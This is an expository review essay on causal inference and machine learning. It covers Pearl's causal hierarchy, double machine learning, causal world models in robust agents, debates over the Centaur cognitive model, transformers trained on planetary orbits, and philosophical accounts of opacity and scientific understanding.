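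Answers at a higher level determine those below it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), for example, treats plain observation as an intervention that changes nothing. The reverse does not hold, even with a perfect experiment. Suppose the hospital assigned the operations at random and found the rates just calculated, so that out of every 100 patients, open surgery (A) would fail in about 17 and B in about 22. If those 17 are all among the 22, A would have cured only 5 of the patients for whom B failed. If the 17 are all people whom B would have cured, A would have cured all 22. The trial results would be the same in both cases. According to *3 layer causal hierarchy*, a short note hosted at UCLA, calculating counterfactual answers requires structural equations or some knowledge of their properties.

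Bareinboim and colleagues show what can be calculated with the equations. In their invented example, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps the resistant patients and harms the rest, and doctors prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only resistant patients have. Of those who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, against 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if officials gave it to everyone, only 25 per cent would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40 per cent would. The doctors' prescribing does better than either policy, with 44 per cent surviving. Of the untreated patients who died, the drug would have saved about 2 per cent.

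Their causal hierarchy theorem shows in general that data from one level almost never fix all the answers at the next. "Almost never" means that exceptions make up a vanishing share (measure zero) of all possible structural causal models. For nearly any process that could have produced a set of observations, some other process would produce the same observations but respond differently to at least one intervention. Collecting more observations or using a faster computer does not resolve this ambiguity.

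Researchers can still learn causes from records if they add assumptions. The kidney-stone calculation relied on one from outside the table, that stone size came before treatment and was the only confounder. Most of causal inference is finding out which assumptions are enough to answer which questions.

### Pearl's case against data fitting

Pearl (2021), in *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, turned this into a criticism of a research programme built on the view that all knowledge comes from data. On this view, a simple learner with enough experience should eventually arrive at whatever concepts it needs, including cause and effect. Pearl calls this data fitting and contrasts it with data interpreting, in which people bring models of how the data arose. His three arguments concern expediency, transparency and explainability.

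In his argument from expediency, Pearl says that learning should make use of the science we already have. He reasons that evolution is too slow to copy, because most mutations are useless, and that many urgent problems come with scarce, unreliable data. In the first months of COVID-19, for example, people had to act largely on existing models of how epidemics spread. Someone deciding which data to collect or which experiment to run also needs expectations about the results.

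The premise about scarce data is the stronger one. Ordinary training does not depend on lucky mutations, because it does not adjust the weights at random. Pearl acknowledges that the fitting approach has had impressive success where data are plentiful, as in speech recognition.

Pearl's notion of transparency concerns which questions a model can be used to answer, rather than whether people can read it. A system must store what it learns in some form, and that form limits the questions it can be used to answer. A table of associations, however large, is not enough to answer questions about interventions. Pearl therefore wants machine-learning researchers to study causal models and use them to guide their work. The hierarchy theorem supports his premise about associations, but it follows only that a system needs causal content to answer causal questions, not that people have to supply that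 content.

The third argument is that people eventually use the inferences, and they organise what they know by cause and effect, so researchers have to express results in those terms. This applies much more to a doctor choosing a treatment than to a post office sorting letters. The argument also concerns how results are communicated, and one could accept it while fitting the model by any method. Weber would have added that people organise their knowledge of one another by purposes as well as causes.

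Elsewhere Pearl has said that purely statistical systems cannot reason about interventions at all, and so cannot be the basis of strong AI. His 2021 conclusion is milder. He accepts that radical empiricism may describe evolution correctly, and recommends a hybrid of fitting and interpreting. An addendum records his disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, over which part of the hybrid should guide the other. Pearl thinks causal inference should guide the search for causes even when a machine does the searching, because finding a needle in a haystack is hard and, he writes, "probably impossible if you haven't seen a needle before".

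### Learners that intervene

Pearl's criticism has much less force when the data come from interventions. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning, in which a program acts and learns from the results, at the level of intervention. If the hospital assigns operations at random and fits an ordinary predictive model to the results in the same way as before, the model's estimate of P(y | x) is also an estimate of P(y | do(x)), because random assignment removes any link between stone size and operation.

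So "data fitting" is too broad a name for what Pearl opposes. But anyone who answers him this way accepts that passive records are not enough. Experiments also leave counterfactual questions open, and they directly test only the actions somebody tried. A bank that experiments with interest rates learns nothing about longer repayment periods. Someone also has to decide which experiments are worth running, which was part of Pearl's point about expediency.

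### Machine learning built for causal questions

In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman argues that machine learning can provide causal explanations when researchers design it for that purpose, and he divides the work into two steps.

The first is to find the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. One method starts with lines between all the variables and removes the line between any two that are independent given the others. A classifier can test for this independence. Researchers construct a version of the data in which the two variables are independent, then train the classifier to tell the two versions apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, the variables are probably independent in the original data too. If the data contain only two variables, though, no test of this kind can show which one causes the other.

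Other methods score whole graphs by how well they fit the data. They always produce a complete graph, but it may be wrong. In one experiment that Buijsman describes, a method based on neural networks found one true arrow in 54 of 100 runs and drew it backwards in 35. It also drew the same false arrow in 95 of the runs, so a method can repeat a result consistently even when that result is wrong.

The second step is to measure how strong each effect is. Buijsman recommends double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues developed. Write T for the treatment, X for the confounders and θ for the effect one wants to know:

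y = θT + g(X) + noise

T = m(X) + noise

A predictive model fits only something like the first equation and ignores how X influences who gets treated. Double machine learning uses both equations. In the kidney data, it first predicts the operation from stone size, since 24 per cent of patients with small stones had open surgery and 77 per cent of those with large ones did. It then predicts success from size, which gives 88 per cent for small stones and 72 per cent for large ones. Finally, it subtracts each prediction from what actually happened and regresses the leftover success on the leftover treatment. Open surgery comes out 5.4 percentage points better, whereas in the raw comparison it was 4.6 points worse. With a single confounder, a simpler calculation would do. The method becomes useful when there are hundreds of confounders, because flexible models can learn g and m without anyone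 specifying their shape.

In a study that Buijsman cites, Cao and colleagues applied the method to chemical dispersants for oil spills. The dispersants slowed the breakdown of oil in less salty water and sped it up in saltier water. That result can help a chemist decide when to use them.

Buijsman insists that ordinary predictive models cannot do this work. His example is a model described by Caruana and colleagues, which gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The hospital had been sending such patients straight to intensive care. That care was a consequence of the asthma, like the fever after the operation, so Buijsman isn't quite right to call it a confounder. The model may have been correct about how these patients fare under existing practice, but using the low score to send them home would be dangerous, because it would remove the treatment that kept their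 risk low. Buijsman adds that a readable causal diagram extracted from such a model would contain the same misleading arrow from asthma to lower risk.

In his reply, he supports machine learning as a tool but concedes Pearl's main point. The methods for finding causal graphs depend on causal assumptions themselves, and double machine learning needs a causal graph first.

### What an agent must know to cope with change

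Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system cannot adapt to a wide enough range of new conditions without causal knowledge, even if its design includes other useful biases. They measure adaptation by regret, the gap between an agent's expected score and the best possible one. If an agent's regret stays small under a large set of interventions on its environment, the agent has learned an approximate causal model of that environment. If there is no regret at all, the model is exact.

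The proof infers the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified case, an agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether a borrower will miss a payment, and the guess doesn't affect the outcome. We tell the agent that, with probability q, we will make the payment ourselves, so it won't be missed. Otherwise, we will set the instalment high and not intervene further. If p is the chance that a high instalment leads to a missed payment, the overall chance of a missed payment is (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent guesses "missed" as long as this is above one half. If it changes its guess at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. This gives us P(missed | do(high instalment)) without observing any borrowers. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind recover the whole causal graph, with its probabilities, for everything that affects the agent's score.

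They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. She has to judge their risks without first experimenting on them. To do this well across many such changes, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

Richens and Everitt's theorem partly supports both sides. It holds for any architecture and any training method, so nobody has to write the causal model in by hand, though Pearl's readers might have supposed otherwise. But the system still needs a causal model. Richens and Everitt also warn that rewarding an agent for adapting does not guarantee that it will learn the model, because the training data may not contain enough information to identify it, in which case the hierarchy theorem applies again.

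The proof requires the agent to cope with interventions on every relevant variable in the environment, which is far more than the cancer-detecting network showed by succeeding at a second hospital. It also covers only tasks where the agent's decision does not change the environment, which excludes a surgeon choosing an operation. Richens and Everitt expected that this restriction could be removed, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists a later paper that, judging by its title, does so.

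Saying that an agent has "learned a causal model" means that its choices, taken together, contain the same information as such a model, though not necessarily as a legible diagram inside the agent. Richens and Everitt recovered causal graphs from simulated agents in 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and the errors in the graphs grew with the agents' regret. Doing the same for a large system would require observing its behavior under an enormous number of changes to its environment.

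### Combining the two aims

Some social scientists would rather change what counts as a finished piece of research. *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (Hofman, Watts and colleagues, 2021) has among its co-authors Yarkoni, who had urged psychologists to choose prediction, and Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge. It classifies research by how far it aims at causal effects and how far it tests predictions of outcomes. With the kidney data, a descriptive study reports how often each operation succeeded, an explanatory study estimates whether open surgery raises the chance of success, and a predictive study forecasts which patients will recover under current practice. Integrative modelling, as the paper calls it, would forecast how many patients will recover if the hospital changes its rule for assigning operations, and then check the forecast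 after the change.

Predicting what will happen when a rule changes is a more severe test than either side usually sets itself. A statistically significant effect can be real but too small to help forecast anything, and a model that forecasts accurately can fail as soon as the rule changes. The test also takes more work, since somebody has to change the rule and count the results. Watts's Computational Social Science Lab describes such work as rare. *Beyond playing 20 questions with nature*, by Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), applies the idea to experimental design. It proposes that researchers map a space of possible experiments, sample from it, and test how well theories predict the results across the whole space, rather than test one hypothesis at a time.

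*The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* (Almaatouq and Na, 2026), a review of the programme, acknowledges faults on both sides. Explanatory researchers often study causes one at a time and establish that each has some effect, but not how large it is or how the effects combine. Predictive researchers learn how factors combine, but the patterns they find may not be causal and may not last. The review cites recent studies that integrate the two approaches. The social sciences at large have so far changed more on one side. According to *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (2025), the debates of the 2010s led to a revolution in method, especially in econometrics, which spread causal inference but not the practice of judging theories by their predictions.

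Automated research makes the integrative test easier to run, because a program can propose a change, give a reason for it and run the experiment. *Predictive Credit* (2026) measures how much the stated reason improves forecasts of the result. One control is a "donor" explanation, taken from a different situation. If forecasters do just as well with the donor, they learned nothing specific about the change's effect from the original explanation, however plausible it sounds.

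## Whether accurate prediction shows that a system has found the mechanism

People often reason that a model could hardly predict very accurately unless it had captured the mechanism behind the data. A mechanism is the set of parts and steps that produce an outcome, such as the forces that hold a planet in orbit or the process by which someone chooses between two gambles.

The reasoning has some merit, because lucky guesses rarely hold up over thousands of new cases. But a false model can forecast better than a true one when data are scarce, as the debt-only model did, and more data doesn't fully solve the problem. Johannes Kepler's ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately decades before Isaac Newton described the force responsible. Researchers have recently argued over this inference for two models, one that predicts people's choices and one that predicts orbits. The orbit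 case is easier to judge because physicists know what produces orbits.

### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychological experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues started with Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments with 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They had rewritten every experiment as plain text. Each transcript opens with the instructions, for example to choose repeatedly between slot machines B and C, and then records one participant's choices and the outcome of each. Training penalized only errors in predicting the participants' choices.

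The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with plain Llama and with 14 specialised models, mostly from cognitive science. One of these was a version of prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risky options. They scored each model by its negative log-likelihood, which is the average, over all choices, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the participant's choice. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0, and one that always gave two options equal probability would score 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44 and the specialised models 0.56, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64 and 57 per cent for the choices people made. Centaur did better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments where the researchers could compare them.

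They then tried experiments that differed from the training data. In the two-step task, a player picks one of two spaceships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other ship's planet 30 per cent of the time. The player then picks one of two aliens there, who may hand over treasure. Psych-101 contains this game, but the new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Another experiment added a third option to a familiar choice between two. A third used logical reasoning problems from a law school admission test, a kind the researchers had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

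| Test (lower scores are better) | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur's largest lead is partly due to a weak baseline. The researchers took the specialised model's settings from a two-option experiment, the most similar one in Psych-101. Those settings hardly transferred to the three-option task, where the model did little better than random guessing, which scores 1.10.

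In these tests, Centaur always received the participant's real earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also ran it on its own earlier choices, which is harder because early mistakes can carry forward. In the two-step task, some simulated players repeated whichever choice had just been rewarded, some planned around the ships' usual destinations, and others mixed the two. The spread of strategies was much like that among human players. In a study of economic games, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64 per cent accuracy but those of artificial players with only 35 per cent. The human participants in the original study had shown the same pattern.

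Binz and colleagues call Centaur a foundation model of human cognition. They write that the next step is to translate it into a unified theory, so they do not claim to have one yet. Much of the controversy is about how far the name and the scores suggest that they already have such a theory.

### Severe tests and human limits

The critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well. Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, also call Psych-101 a valuable resource. They object that nobody had put Centaur through severe tests, which philosophers of science usually define as tests that a theory would probably fail if it were false. Psychologists often choose between theories by looking at particular effects, such as a collapse in people's performance after a small change to a memory task. A model can miss an effect like this and still have an excellent average score over ten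 million choices, because most of those choices have nothing to do with the effect. The solo simulations partly answered this objection, since Centaur could have failed them, but they covered only three kinds of experiment.

The same critics say that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of the human mind and therefore behaves in "wildly implausible" ways when someone makes simple changes to an experiment or gives it absurd instructions. People, for example, can keep only about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur has the full text of a session, up to roughly 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), available at every choice. If a person's choice depends on having forgotten something, a model with the whole record can learn that such choices are common, but it will not make them by forgetting.

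Finally, they object that it is unclear what theoretical insight anyone would gain even if Centaur did behave like a person in such cases. This worry applies to more than one model. In the subtitle of *When prediction replaces explanation*, Knauff, Butz and colleagues (2026) call that replacement a threat to psychological science.

### An instruction to press J

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur's success depends on the task it is supposed to do, using the four tasks on which it fitted people's behaviour best. In one of these tasks, participants learn which trees grow well in which garden, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. In the first condition, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points. In the second, they deleted everything except the sequence of keys pressed. In the third,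 they replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Liu and Ding argued that if Centaur followed instructions, it should now choose J throughout and fit the human data badly. But it still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models in all four tasks, both with the misleading instruction and with no instructions. When it had only the key presses, it outperformed those models in two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

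The test with the false order to press J is weaker than it looks, because the transcripts still recorded the real participants' choices, including many that were not J. After a few trials, anyone reading them would see that the participant was not obeying the order and would stop expecting J. A fairer test would use only the first choice, before any recorded choice could contradict the order, or data from people who really had been told to press J. Centaur also fitted the choices significantly better with the original instructions than in any altered condition, so the instructions made some difference.

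The result from the condition with only the key presses is harder to answer. It suggests that some of Centaur's lead comes from patterns in the sequence itself, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. A supplementary check by Binz and colleagues is consistent with this. In two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between sooner and later rewards, they had Centaur predict each response without the person's earlier ones, and its lead over the specialised models disappeared. Those models used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could normally use the transcript to adjust to the individual.

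Such patterns are relevant to psychology, since people tend to repeat their choices and the standard model of the two-step task has a term for this. But a system can use this tendency to predict choices without representing spaceships, planets or gardens, so its beating a specialised model on average is poor evidence that it performs the task as people do.

### The ascription fallacy

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) call the general mistake the ascription fallacy, a term they take from Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc. Someone commits it by observing that a machine produces the same outputs as people and then explaining the machine's outputs with the theory that explains the human ones. An aeroplane and a bird both fly, but nobody would use the aeroplane to explain how a bird's wings work. They argue that this mistake is easy to make with Centaur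 because its training rewarded only agreement with human choices. We should therefore expect a close fit whether or not Centaur works as people do.

They tried to show this with five language models that had no training on Psych-101. On the two-step task, where lower scores are better, the best of the five, based on Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.54, and the other four scored between 0.55 and 0.58. Centaur's published score was 0.51, and the specialised model scored 0.61.

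These figures do not show that an ordinary language model predicts people as well as Centaur does from the same information. Da Pelo and colleagues gave their systems a file listing, for each trial, where each ship would fly and which aliens would hand over treasure, which no participant knew. When the researchers withheld the current trial's outcomes, the scores of two of the systems rose to 0.67 and 0.69, about as bad as tossing a coin. The researchers also had to estimate their systems' probabilities by asking for each choice 150 times and counting the answers, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. They warn against treating the comparison as like for like.

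The experiment still supports the argument in an odd way. It shows that a system can get a respectable score by looking up the outcomes in advance, which no participant could have done.

Binz and colleagues offered two further kinds of evidence that Centaur resembles people. Its uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took over it, and its internal activity helped to predict brain scans better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the uncertainty is calculated from the same choice probabilities, so the response times add little independent evidence. This seems right. Their reply about the brain scans is less convincing. They asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions and got correlations as high as 0.93 with the human pattern. But their instructions included an example of such a pattern, and they acknowledge that the models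 may largely have copied its general shape. The experiment still shows that a high correlation can be easy to obtain.

They judge a system by whether it works in the way a cognitive theory requires, not by its outputs alone. For the two-step task they list four requirements: updating the value of each option after each outcome, planning with the ships' usual destinations, keeping information available between choice and reward, and having a limited memory. By their count, Centaur meets only the requirement to keep information available. But they based this on Centaur's general design, without looking at what it computes during the game. Its weights are fixed while it plays, as they say, but its internal activity changes with every new outcome in the transcript and might hold something like a running value. Neither the architecture nor Centaur's scores can show whether it does.

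### Using Centaur to improve a readable theory

The original article contains the best reply to the complaint that Centaur adds nothing to theory. In one example, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to correct a human-readable theory. Participants in the experiment chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time, had each rated every product 1 if they approved of it and 0 if they did not.

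The original study had considered three strategies. Each adds up a product's approvals with certain weights, and a higher total makes people more likely to choose it:

weighted adding: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6

equal weighting: 1, 1, 1, 1

take-the-best: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125

In take-the-best, each expert's weight is larger than the combined weight of all less reliable experts, so the most reliable expert who approves of only one of the products always decides.

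The researchers gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length, and asked it to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its suggestions was that people count approvals and turn to the most reliable expert only if the count is tied. Binz and colleagues wrote this down as a formal model and compared it with the others by the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

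Here L is the probability the model gives to all the observed choices, and k is the number of parameters fitted to them. A lower AIC is better. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC, so it improves the score only if it raises ln L by more than 1. The new model scored 181.7, better than the three original strategies but much worse than Centaur's 72.5.

That gap meant the readable model was missing some predictable choices. To find them, the researchers used scientific regret minimisation, a method from Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths. They looked at the ten choices where Centaur's predictions most outperformed the readable model's. In one, experts 1 and 4 approved product A, and experts 2, 3 and 4 approved product B. Counting approvals favours B by three to two, but the participant chose A. In the other choices, people also picked the product that had fewer approvals but the support of a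 more reliable expert.

So the researchers replaced the either-or rule with an average. If σ is a number between 0 and 1 that varies from person to person, the new score for a product is σ times its take-the-best total plus (1 − σ) times its number of approvals. In the example this gives

A: 1.125σ + 2(1 − σ)

B: 0.875σ + 3(1 − σ)

and A comes out ahead if σ is above 0.8. The AIC fell to 71.7, level with Centaur, for a model with two adjustable numbers per person, σ and the amount of randomness in their choices.

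This answers the charge that prediction contributes nothing to theory. Centaur served as the kind of benchmark Shmueli recommended. It showed how much of people's behaviour the theory had yet to account for and where to look for what was missing. The method normally needs a large dataset for each experiment to train an accurate predictor. This experiment had fewer than 100 participants, so a general model was much more useful than it would have been for a well-studied task.

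The revision does not show that Centaur works by averaging two rules, because a different black box that predicted the same ten choices correctly would have led the researchers to the same revision. They also revised the model after seeing some of the data they then scored it on. The AIC penalizes the extra parameter but not the search for the right formula, so the result needs checking on new participants.

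The new formula also does not show that people combine simple rules rather than weigh up all the experts, although Binz and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. Both rules are weighted sums, and an average of two weighted sums is another weighted sum. For a person with σ = 0.9, the formula gives the four experts weights of 1, 0.55, 0.325 and about 0.21. Someone who used no simple rules but trusted the experts in those proportions, the first nearly twice as much as the second, would make exactly the same choices. The weighted-adding model lost the comparison because its weights were fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which are too close together. The data are evidence against those weights, but they do not show whether people combine rules or weigh the experts unevenly. A readable theory can therefore leave the mechanism as uncertain as an unreadable one does, although people who read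 the readable theory can see the problem and design an experiment to resolve it.

### A network that predicts orbits

Nobody knows the true process behind people's choices, so no one can compare it with what Centaur does. Planets allow a direct comparison. Newton's law states that the gravitational force between two bodies is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

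In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on simulated solar systems. They computed the motion from Newton's laws, varying the masses, positions and starting velocities and choosing orbits shaped like those of known planets outside our solar system. Given the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, the network learned to predict the next positions very accurately, even for solar systems it had not seen.

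To test whether the network had also learned about forces, the researchers trained it a little further on a small set of examples whose correct output was the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented the relevant quantities should need few examples, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on its force predictions. The resulting formulas did not resemble Newton's law, and they differed depending on which solar systems were sampled. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned many separate rules of thumb, each of which worked for some orbits.

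The researchers call the general method an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another. In the board game Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers gave every position a random label of 0 or 1. They then took a network that had already learned to predict moves, trained it on a few labelled sequences, and tested it on others. They repeated this with many sets of labels, measuring how often the network gave the same answer for two sequences that end in the same position, and how often it gave different answers for two that end in different positions. Both measures are necessary because a network that always answered 1 would score perfectly on the first.

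The Othello networks grouped positions by which moves were legal next rather than by where the pieces stood, which is all a network needs to predict a legal move. The researchers found the same tendency in a third set of problems, about positions on a lattice. Networks that did better on the probe also did better when trained for new tasks that depend on the true state, so the failure matters in practice.

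The result refutes the simple inference from accurate prediction to mechanism, because the orbit network predicts accurately without having the mechanism in a usable form. It is less clear how far the result applies to other systems. The orbit network learned only from coordinates, whereas a large language model such as the one underlying Centaur was probably trained on thousands of texts that discuss Newton's law, so it might do better or fail differently. The probe's result also depends on the procedure used to train the network further, which could fail to bring out useful information the network contains about forces.

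### Three changes that recover the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given the network bins instead of numerical coordinates. Each bin started with its own random list of 768 numbers, so before training, two neighbouring bins were as unrelated as two on opposite sides of the solar system.

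Liu and colleagues examined how well the trained network had reconstructed the map. They looked for a weighted sum of each bin's numbers that would recover its true coordinate, and the fit scored about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The network represented positions roughly, but a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, and a network with such a poor map cannot compute distances reliably.

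They therefore gave their own networks coordinates as ordinary numbers. This made small errors build up when a network predicted many steps ahead, so they added random noise to the positions during training, which taught it to recover from slight mistakes. With these two changes a network could fit ellipses to the orbits, much as Kepler had done, but it still did not represent forces. For that they also had to limit how far back it could look. If r is a planet's position relative to its sun, M is the sun's mass and Δt is a short interval, Newton's laws give approximately

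next r = 2 × current r − previous r − GM(Δt)² × current r/|current r|³

The last term is the effect of gravity. A network given fifty past positions can find the ellipse that fits them and continue along it, but a network given only the last two has to compute that term to predict well. In these experiments, networks given a long history learned Kepler's kind of solution, and those given a very short one learned Newton's.

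This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to find mechanisms with learned models, because the changes were simple and nobody wrote the law of gravity into the network. But the researchers limited the history because they knew that Newton's equations need only the last two positions. A scientist studying an unknown system would not know which limit to choose. Their simulated planets also all moved around a sun of the same mass. If the mass varied and the network had no other information about it, two positions would not be enough to predict the next.

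Ellipses and forces both predict the path of a single planet well, so accuracy on such paths does not show which one a network uses. An intervention such as adding a second large planet would make their predictions differ, because the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses but the rule for the force between two bodies would still hold. Richens and Everitt's theorem requires success under a wide range of interventions for a similar reason, and the networks trained on undisturbed orbits never had to meet that requirement.

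### Building mechanisms into the model

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) use the orbit experiment in a broader argument about how scientists should build learned models. One popular plan is to train a model to predict as well as possible and then look inside it for the mechanism. They object that this reveals how the model works, and explains the world only if the model learned the world's mechanisms in training. They describe the record so far as mixed. Researchers have found features in protein models that match known biological structures, such as the sites where molecules bind. In models of single cells, however, one investigation found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes regulate which. Such models also do no better than simpler methods at predicting the effects of altering a gene.

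Their alternative is the mechanistic world model. It would keep a library of mechanisms, each made up of a transformation and a description of the kinds of variable that it applies to. Gravity, for example, might be one entry that takes two masses and a distance. To explain a particular system, the model would assign the system's variables to those roles, so the same entry could serve for the Earth and the Moon or for Jupiter and the Sun. Training would look for the variables, mechanisms and assignments that minimise

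prediction error + complexity of the library + cost of poor reuse across systems

Ordinary training includes only the first term, sometimes with a general penalty on complexity. The extra terms are meant to give a larger penalty to using a separate rule of thumb for each set of orbits than to using one rule that works for all of them.

This would address the failure that Vafa and colleagues found, but it is still a proposal. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system does all of it, and that sufficiently large predictive models might eventually develop some of the same properties without it. Liu and colleagues' results also weaken the case for such a thorough redesign, at least for simple physics, because an ordinary transformer came to represent forces after three modest changes. A small library may also be false. The formula for choosing products was short and fitted as well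 as Centaur, but that did not establish how people choose.

Posner and colleagues also want new benchmarks built from systems whose variables and mechanisms are known, so that researchers can check what a model has recovered instead of relying on its accuracy. Simulated planets are suitable. For human choice, the nearest substitute is an experiment for which the rival accounts predict different results, such as one that changes the experts' reliability halfway through and records how each person's choices change.

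## Scientific understanding through models that people cannot read

Scientists fit networks mostly to phenomena that, unlike the orbits of planets, they cannot yet explain. A network that predicts such a phenomenon well may be far too complicated for anyone to read. Even if the network has learned the mechanism, it might not help its users understand the phenomenon.

### Understanding, explanation and *Verstehen*

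Scientific understanding is a grasp of why a phenomenon occurs that lets a person reason about new cases. Models can predict far more than people understand. AlphaFold2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, and the database of its predictions covers more than 200 million proteins, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. Boge and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2 does not explain how the chain of amino acids folds into that shape. They quote Greg Bowman, director of the protein-simulation project Folding@home, who still wants to know what moving parts a folded protein has and how to design drugs that turn the protein off.

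Having an explanation is not enough for understanding either. A student can correctly repeat that the Moon's gravity causes the tides and still not know how the tides would change if the Moon were twice as far away. There may also be a weaker kind of understanding that needs no explanation. Someone who knows how biologists classify animals, and which traits tend to go together, grasps a good deal about the animal kingdom without knowing why any of it is true.

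*Verstehen* is a different kind of understanding, of what an action means to the people involved. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* discusses a model by Thomas Schelling that happens to show the difference. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. This repeats until no coin has to move. The two kinds end up segregated, although the rule allows every coin to stay in a mixed neighbourhood. If the coins were people, we could understand each move in Weber's sense and still be surprised by the result.

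### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of opacity, originally for computer simulations. Under this definition, quoted in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026), a process is essentially opaque to someone at a given time if that person's nature makes it impossible to know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". A trade secret is not opaque in this sense, because the obstacle is the owner's refusal to disclose it, not the limits of the human mind. The definition does not specify which elements are relevant, and much of the later argument is about that.

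A learned model is opaque if people cannot follow its steps, or cannot relate those steps to anything they know. Florian Boge calls deep neural networks "doubly opaque" because we know too little about how they function and about what they learn. Either kind of ignorance can occur without the other. Someone who asks a computer for 7! (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) knows what the answer stands for, but may not know whether the program multiplied up from 1 or down from 7. Conversely, anyone can check how a single unit in a network adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result, and still not know whether that number stands for anything.

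*Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022) summarises Kathleen Creel's distinction between three levels of opacity about how a system works. Functional opacity is not knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural opacity is not knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run opacity is not knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine and particular data.

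Boge is more worried about what a network has learned. Networks in particle physics seem to recover the invariant mass of a decayed particle, a quantity that physicists calculate from the energies and momenta of its fragments, even though nobody gave them the concept. Researchers could recognise it because they already had the concept. A network that relied on an unknown property could make a real discovery, but physicists would have no way to explain what it had discovered. *Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) describes a related problem for models that look for patterns in unlabelled data. Suppose such a model sorts cells into twelve groups. To say what the groups are, a biologist needs a theory of cell types, which may be the theory she hoped to improve with the model.

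### Sullivan's case for looking outside the model

Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence linking a model to the world, rather than by the model's opacity. We can ask of Schelling's board how the simulation works, how a town could become segregated, or why actual towns are segregated. The first question is only about the model. To show how a town could become segregated without any racist institution, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, we also have to say that the coins stand for residents and the empty squares for vacant homes. To explain why actual towns are segregated, we need evidence that real people move for the reason assumed in the model. There was no such evidence when Schelling introduced his model, and limited evidence arrived only in the early 1990s.

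Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence link uncertainty. If discriminatory institutions had turned out to cause all segregation, Schelling's model would explain none of it, even though its rule is easy to follow. Someone who has the evidence can ignore many details of the simulation, such as its programming language or where a particular coin moved.

She accepts that we could not use the model to explain anything if all we knew was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out. She thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because engineers know how training works and can check roughly which parts of an image affected the output. Engineers can use such checks to discover, for example, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

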